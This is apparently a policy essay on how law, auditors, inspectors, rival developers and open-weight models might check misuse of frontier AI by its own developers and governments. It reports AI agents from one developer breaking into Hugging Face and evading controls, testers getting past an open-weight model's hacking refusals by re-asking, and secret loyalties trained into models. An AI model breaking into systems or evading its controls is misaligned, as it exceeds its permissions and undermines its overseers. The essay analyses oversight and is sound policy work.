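The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent a million dollars on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine could be substantial, because the maximum rises with the company's sales. For a developer with $50 billion in sales, it would be $1.5 billion.

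### Which provisions reach a company's leaders

The state laws revolve around catastrophic risk, and their definition leaves out most misuse by the people in charge. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, gives the wording that New York and Illinois also use. A single incident has to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of these things:

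- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that hacks a rival company by itself and does enough damage meets the second condition, but the same attack apparently doesn't if the chief executive supervises it from start to finish. Reading customers' files and slanting a chatbot's answers about a bill fall outside the definition altogether. A coup could kill thousands of people and still not qualify if officers directed the AI throughout, unless the AI also helped with one of the listed weapons.

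Data protection, fraud and trade secret law already prohibit some of this conduct. The new laws could add a way to discover it, but their incident reports add little because the state definitions of a reportable incident mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they caused no known injuries or catastrophic damage. California's law would therefore probably have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

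The European code has a much lower threshold. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have 15 days to report a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, which might include using a model to search customers' personal data unlawfully. However, an executive who ordered such a search would also have a say in whether the company reported it.

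The code is the only one of these texts that clearly treats senior managers as a possible danger. Its definition of insider threats to sensitive resources begins with "senior management". The code also covers versions of a model with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't limit its assessments to the public version. Signatories must assess the risk of AI manipulating large populations or important decision-makers, and the definition of this risk doesn't exclude manipulation by the developer. The code mentions concentration of power only as one of many examples that companies should consider when they draw up their own list of risks.

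#### Employees who report their superiors

California's most useful provisions protect whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a violation of the act or a danger to the public from catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

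Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a complaint with an officer or director it accuses. That exception would be important if someone accused the chief executive, although their closest colleagues might still read the complaint.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer ordered to train a secret loyalty into a model. That engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. So would an employee who sees the sales team reading customers' contracts, because this is neither a catastrophic risk nor an obvious violation of SB 53.

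A company could narrow this gap voluntarily by adding rules to its published safety framework, because breaking those rules would violate the state law. If the framework required two people to approve any use of a helpful-only model, the attorney general could enforce that requirement, and risk staff could safely report that the chief executive had ignored it. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders, although a modification that the chief executive has approved may count as authorised.

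#### What an Illinois auditor would see

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary to judge whether a developer has complied, and must assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. An auditor who compared the access logs with the company's rules might well find that an executive had skipped an approval.

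However, nobody has asked the auditor to look for misuse as such, so a developer could pass even if an executive used a model for an improper purpose with all the right approvals. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It is not allowed to make payment depend on the result, but it can hire someone else the following year. Illinois receives a copy of the report with the developer's redactions, and the developer keeps the full version.

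Good auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins point out that accounting firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

New York could require more reporting without passing another law. The law's text, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the new office that enforces it consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might ask each developer how many people can use its internal models without safeguards, and whether those models can read customer data. A developer could object that customer data has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it would be harder to make that objection about the number of people with unrestricted access.

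### The European Commission's questions

The break-ins of summer 2026 may settle how far the AI Act applies to a developer's own research. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, for information about the break-ins. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

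KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the European Commission sent each of the two companies two requests and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

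If the Commission wins such a case, it will have shown that European law can deal with an accident during internal research, but that would help less against misuse by managers. On the official's reading, the Act applies because a model escaped and affected somebody outside. If a developer quietly used a model to summarise customers' contracts for its sales team, the model would not have escaped, so the Commission would have to argue instead that the developer had put it into service for its own use.

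It would also have to learn of the practice. The questions in October followed public announcements by the companies and one of the victims.

### Inspectors at reactors and laboratories

Regulators in other dangerous industries can observe a company's operations without waiting for it to announce them. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. Federal rules give a resident inspector the same access as a regular employee and forbid the operator to warn staff that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators similar access, but unlike a nuclear operator, they can withdraw it.

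Nuclear inspectors also have physical things to measure. A power station is hard to hide, and international inspectors can count and seal nuclear material so that a theft shows up as missing material. By contrast, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and misusing a model doesn't require taking anything.

Work with dangerous biological agents is a closer comparison, because the material is small, it can multiply, and an insider may be the main threat. An American laboratory must register before it can hold agents such as anthrax or the Ebola virus. The government checks the background of everyone with access, the laboratory records who handled what, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. A similar system for AI would register each unrestricted model, approve every user by name, including the chief executive, and log every session.

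Registration can't reveal a model that nobody has registered. In 2014 a government scientist in a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that decades of inspections had missed. An unregistered copy of a model would be at least as easy to overlook, although the many chips needed to run a large model are harder to hide.

The comparison mostly fails because whether a model is being misused can depend on the purpose. An inspector can tell that a technician shouldn't have taken anthrax home without knowing why they did it. But a model may properly summarise 10,000 contracts for the customers who own them, while summarising one of those contracts for the developer's sales team would be improper. To tell the difference, an inspector has to know what people asked the model to do and for whom.

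Nobody could read every request made to a developer's internal model, so it matters a great deal which ones inspectors read. In an invented example, suppose the model handles a million requests a month, and 20 of them are improper. An inspector who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If all 20 came from a small group with unrestricted access, who made 10,000 requests between them, reading 1,000 of that group's requests at random would raise the chance to about 88%. The inspector might not recognise an improper request, but a regulator would probably still gain more from a list of the people with special access than from a much larger staff.

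Inspectors who read logs would also see customers' secrets and the developer's research plans. This is a real drawback, but other industries have faced it too, and Kwon and Casper cite banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as precedents for confidential reporting to regulators.

They also suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or has reduced the system's safeguards, and not on whether the company calls it research. Regulators would find this hard to verify. A threshold for how much computing a model uses is easier to check, but it would miss an executive who asks only a few questions. Their most promising option for misuse by leaders may be to make executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent how the company uses its models. A fine on the company does little to deter the person who lied, because shareholders bear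 the cost.

### When companies help to write the rules

Developers have a strong interest in keeping such duties light, and some influence over them. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The bill also dropped a provision that let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covers. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does not give the attorney general that right.

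Companies are also spending more on politics. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. The sums going to campaign groups are much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI rules and whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

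Companies that support regulation have their own preferences about what it should require. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that this part was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

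The part about state laws matters most for misuse by developers. A power to block models does little to stop misuse by a company that never meant to release its model. The state laws at least require summaries of internal use, and two of them protect employees who report violations. If a federal law overrode those provisions without replacing them, outsiders would know less about internal use than they do now.

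Laws can still be useful when companies have influenced them. Illinois has adopted the kind of audit that California dropped, and its audits start two years earlier than California had planned. Developers also disagree with one another, so legislators can hear both sides from people who know the technology. And a company has to obey a law even if it helped to write it. Company influence is more dangerous with a single federal law, because if companies weakened that one, no state could repair it.

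Lobbying also doesn't explain every omission. California's legislators cited hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of the risks that worried them, and they may not have considered what a developer's own managers could do.

### When the inspector is also a threat

A government that can inspect the strongest AI may also want to use it. This is a serious objection to giving the government more power over developers, since most of the routes to extreme concentration of power that nonplus considers likely involve a head of government.

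Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department shows how this can happen. In early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In provisional rulings, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation under a different law.

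The department had a reasonable argument that the elected government and Congress, rather than Anthropic, should decide what the armed forces may do. But a supplier can normally refuse to sell something, and the customer can go elsewhere. By trying to punish Anthropic beyond cancelling the contract, the government put pressure on every other developer to drop similar restrictions. If the same officials could also halt a company's research or withhold a licence, they could apply that pressure much more quietly.

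This is a good reason to separate the power to inspect from the power to use the model. An inspector needs to read logs, question staff and go to court, none of which requires permission to run the model. The inspecting body can also be independent of the armed forces and the intelligence services, and subject to court review. In the dispute with Anthropic, a court suspended some of the government's measures within weeks.

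Removing outside oversight wouldn't protect developers from a government that wants their models, because the defence department applied its pressure as a customer, without needing an AI safety law. Secrecy might even help such a government, since a company that gave in through a confidential contract would have no duty to tell the public.

The current laws do little about this. All three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the two parties could in principle agree to terms that remove part of California's oversight.

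## Does giving more parties access reduce the risk?

An inspector is weak protection against a government that wants the strongest AI for itself. Another approach is to keep anyone's AI from being far better than everyone else's, so that there is less to gain by misusing it. People who favour this see concentration itself as the problem, and would rely on competing developers, wider access and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

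### The case for spreading capability

If a developer's managers use an internal model to look for a way into a competitor's network, a competitor with an equally good model may already have found and fixed the security holes. Customers who suspect that a chatbot's answers are slanted can compare them with answers from another company's chatbot. Hadshar and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rival developers also have the expertise to expose malpractice and a commercial reason to do so.

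AI capability might stay spread out even if nobody arranges it. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very worrying, but gives reasons why it may not happen. There might be a low limit on how good AI can get at the things that matter most, such as persuasion and AI research. Developers might come to rely less on very large training runs and more on the computing a model uses to answer each question, which could let more companies build leading models. And while companies compete for customers, the public keeps getting better models too.

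Rivals will stop being much of a check on the leader, however, if AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody can catch up.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Its advice to policymakers is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a reply to a writer who thinks AI's new abilities justify restricting what companies may release. They describe the drawbacks of such restrictions and propose making society more resilient to misuse, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this.

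Resilience is useful against misuse by the people who control AI because a defence can work without anyone knowing who the attacker is. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer both from a criminal with a downloaded model and from an AI company's chief executive. But fixing software doesn't stop a developer from reading files that customers have already handed over, or from slanting a chatbot's advice. Defenders also need time, so if a model's hacking ability jumps within a few months, somebody may have to withhold the model while they prepare.

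### What wider access gives attackers

A developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

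Attacks with such models can also be cheap. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is encouraging for anyone worried about misuse by those who control AI, because Hugging Face could respond to one developer's unreleased models with a tool that no developer could switch off.

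Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, so its success doesn't show that a hospital could have done the same.

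### One project or several

Wider access can also bring more competitors into the race, and in the race model, competitors usually take fewer precautions when there are more of them. The opposite extreme is a single project that absorbs all the others. Hadshar and Davidson compare the two options for Western countries.

A single Western project would have no Western rival to race against, although regulation could also restrain a race between several companies. The effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Combining the West's computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to slow down later. But China might combine its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the merged project. Politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

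The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project might have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target.

Merging the Western projects would have a clearer effect on power. The merged project would have no Western rival to expose its misconduct or offer the public a better model. It would probably work more closely with the government, because a president can give more attention to one project than to each of five. Its founders could let many companies sell services based on its models and could restrict its right to lobby or invest in the media. But the project could later drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain overall, but their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

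The risk of serious misuse depends heavily on whether rivals notice it, as an invented example shows. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of attempting a serious misuse in a given year, and each of its rivals has an independent chance *q* of noticing the attempt and stopping it. With five projects, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − *q*)^4)^5.

| Chance that each rival stops an attempt | One project | Five projects |
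|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 30% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% |

Five projects are safer than one only if each rival has at least about a one-in-three chance of stopping an attempt. This comparison understates the risk from a single project, because its leader would have more power to abuse and less fear of discovery. It also overstates the protection rivals provide, since they might all overlook the same misuse or practise it themselves. A rival could well notice an attack on its own network but would hardly ever learn that another company's managers had read a customer's contracts.

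*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites and eventually take in the remaining projects. Governments would join partly to get the advanced chips that such training requires. Belfield thinks the partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by big technology companies or one country.

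Giving allies access might reduce the risk because they could object from the inside. If an American president wanted to use the shared model against domestic opponents, Japanese or German officials might refuse to cooperate, or tell the press. Their refusal would matter only if they controlled something the project needed, such as data centres in their own countries. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms let small groups keep up. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) returned to the idea of a project shared between governments, but Forethought, which published it, has no current plans to take most of that work further.

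### How Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can share a dangerous capability without publishing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix holes in important software before attackers had a similar capability. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The company offered up to $100 million of free use.

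Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government soon became involved. Some agencies wanted access even though the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency was among the organisations with access.

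When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* cites a source who explained that wider use could hamper the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the source was right, the government opposed wider access partly to protect its own use of the model.

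On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both wrote them and decided who met them.

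Ten days later the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. Whether or not the order was justified, organisations in more than 15 countries learned that their access to an American model depends on the US government as well as the developer.

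#### What the restriction achieved

The restriction gave defenders time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. It is hard to say how many attacks this prevented, or how many of the flaws an older model could have found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that spending on finding flaws also rose sharply in that period. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The restriction was also not certain to keep others out. Futurism reports that within weeks Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access.

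Mythos Preview was more clearly ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's staff, and later its partners, could therefore in principle have broken into systems whose owners had nothing comparable to defend them with. Partners that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also gained a commercial advantage over competitors outside the programme, which did not have the model. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic or a partner abused this position.

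OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking, only 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Some people thought the two were about equal, but Epoch AI explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version partners received was much better at building attacks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the stronger version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The stronger version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

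### How closely rivals follow

The leading companies' public models were close in capability in spring 2026. On Epoch AI's general capability index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model on the list, scored 152.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions and tests with private ones. Open-weight models do better on the public tests, perhaps because their developers can prepare for the questions.

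| What the tests measured | Source | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, for models released by June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various abilities, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

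Researchers calculate these lags by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as the new open one and counting the months between them. The figures don't show how long the open model's developer will need to reach today's best score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

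The same lag in months can also become a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task an AI model can complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, and at that rate the same model could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

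Competing companies can therefore be a check on one another in hacking, as long as their models stay this close. Open-weight models are a weaker check, because an organisation that has only these to defend itself may be half a year behind an attacker using the best closed model.

### What the public figures leave out

These figures all describe models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since late February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. On 6 April, the public comparison would still have been reassuring. OpenAI seemed to be slightly ahead, with GPT-5.4 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 155.

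The lag between open-weight models and the best released model doesn't include the time a developer spends using its model before release. If that lag is six months and the developer had already used its model for four months before releasing it, someone who relies on open-weight models is about ten months behind the developer's staff. Outsiders can't calculate this gap if the developer never releases the model. A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one, which did better.

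Developers that keep matching one another's public releases after a short lag probably have similar methods and computing power, so a very long lead in unreleased models would be surprising. But even a short lead can be useful for misuse. Someone who wants to break into a particular network may need the better model for only a few days.

### Sharing the strongest model with a few independent bodies

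A developer can share a model with selected parties without publishing it. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent parties. For capabilities that are too dangerous to share widely, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them only with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says democratic countries should spread data centres and chip supplies among themselves, which would make it harder for any one of them to cut off the rest.

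Each arrangement would have to prevent a different kind of abuse:

| Arrangement | What it could achieve | What it would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks defenders, as in Project Glasswing | Owners of important software fix it early | The developer favouring its friends; partners using the model to attack, or letting thieves get hold of it |
| Auditors and the legislature get the model that the developer's staff use | Independent experts test it for secret loyalties and check the developer's claims | The developer supplying a weaker version or choosing friendly auditors |
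| A government buys critical AI systems from several developers | A secret loyalty in one system doesn't affect them all | Suppliers building on the same model; one official commanding every system |
| Allied governments run a joint project | Several governments can refuse to take part in misuse | One government taking control; all of them agreeing to misuse the model together |

Sharing a model with a few organisations carries less risk of misuse or leaks than sharing it with many. Suppose each organisation with access independently has a 1% chance a year of misusing or leaking the model. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with five organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Anthropic had good reason to go from about 50 partners to about 200, because each partner can fix only its own software. But a handful of auditors might be enough to test a model for secret loyalties.

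Auditors' access would have to match the developer's in practice. AISI's experience with two versions of Mythos Preview shows why an agreement should entitle auditors to the newest internal version and to any version from which the developer has removed safeguards. Auditors would also need a lot of computing power. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) for each simulated attack, and thinks the models would probably do better with more. An auditor with the same model but a tenth of the computing power could miss what the developer's staff can do with it.

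The developer shouldn't be able to choose the auditors alone or cut off their access when they find something embarrassing. A government shouldn't be able to cut off access at short notice either, as the June order did to Anthropic's customers. Legislators might let a court decide disputes about access and require the developer to maintain access until the court rules. Without such protection, a body that criticised the developer or the president would risk losing access to the model it needed to prove its case.

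Even with access to an identical model, auditors would learn only what it can do. They would also need the developer's logs to find out how the developer's staff use the model.
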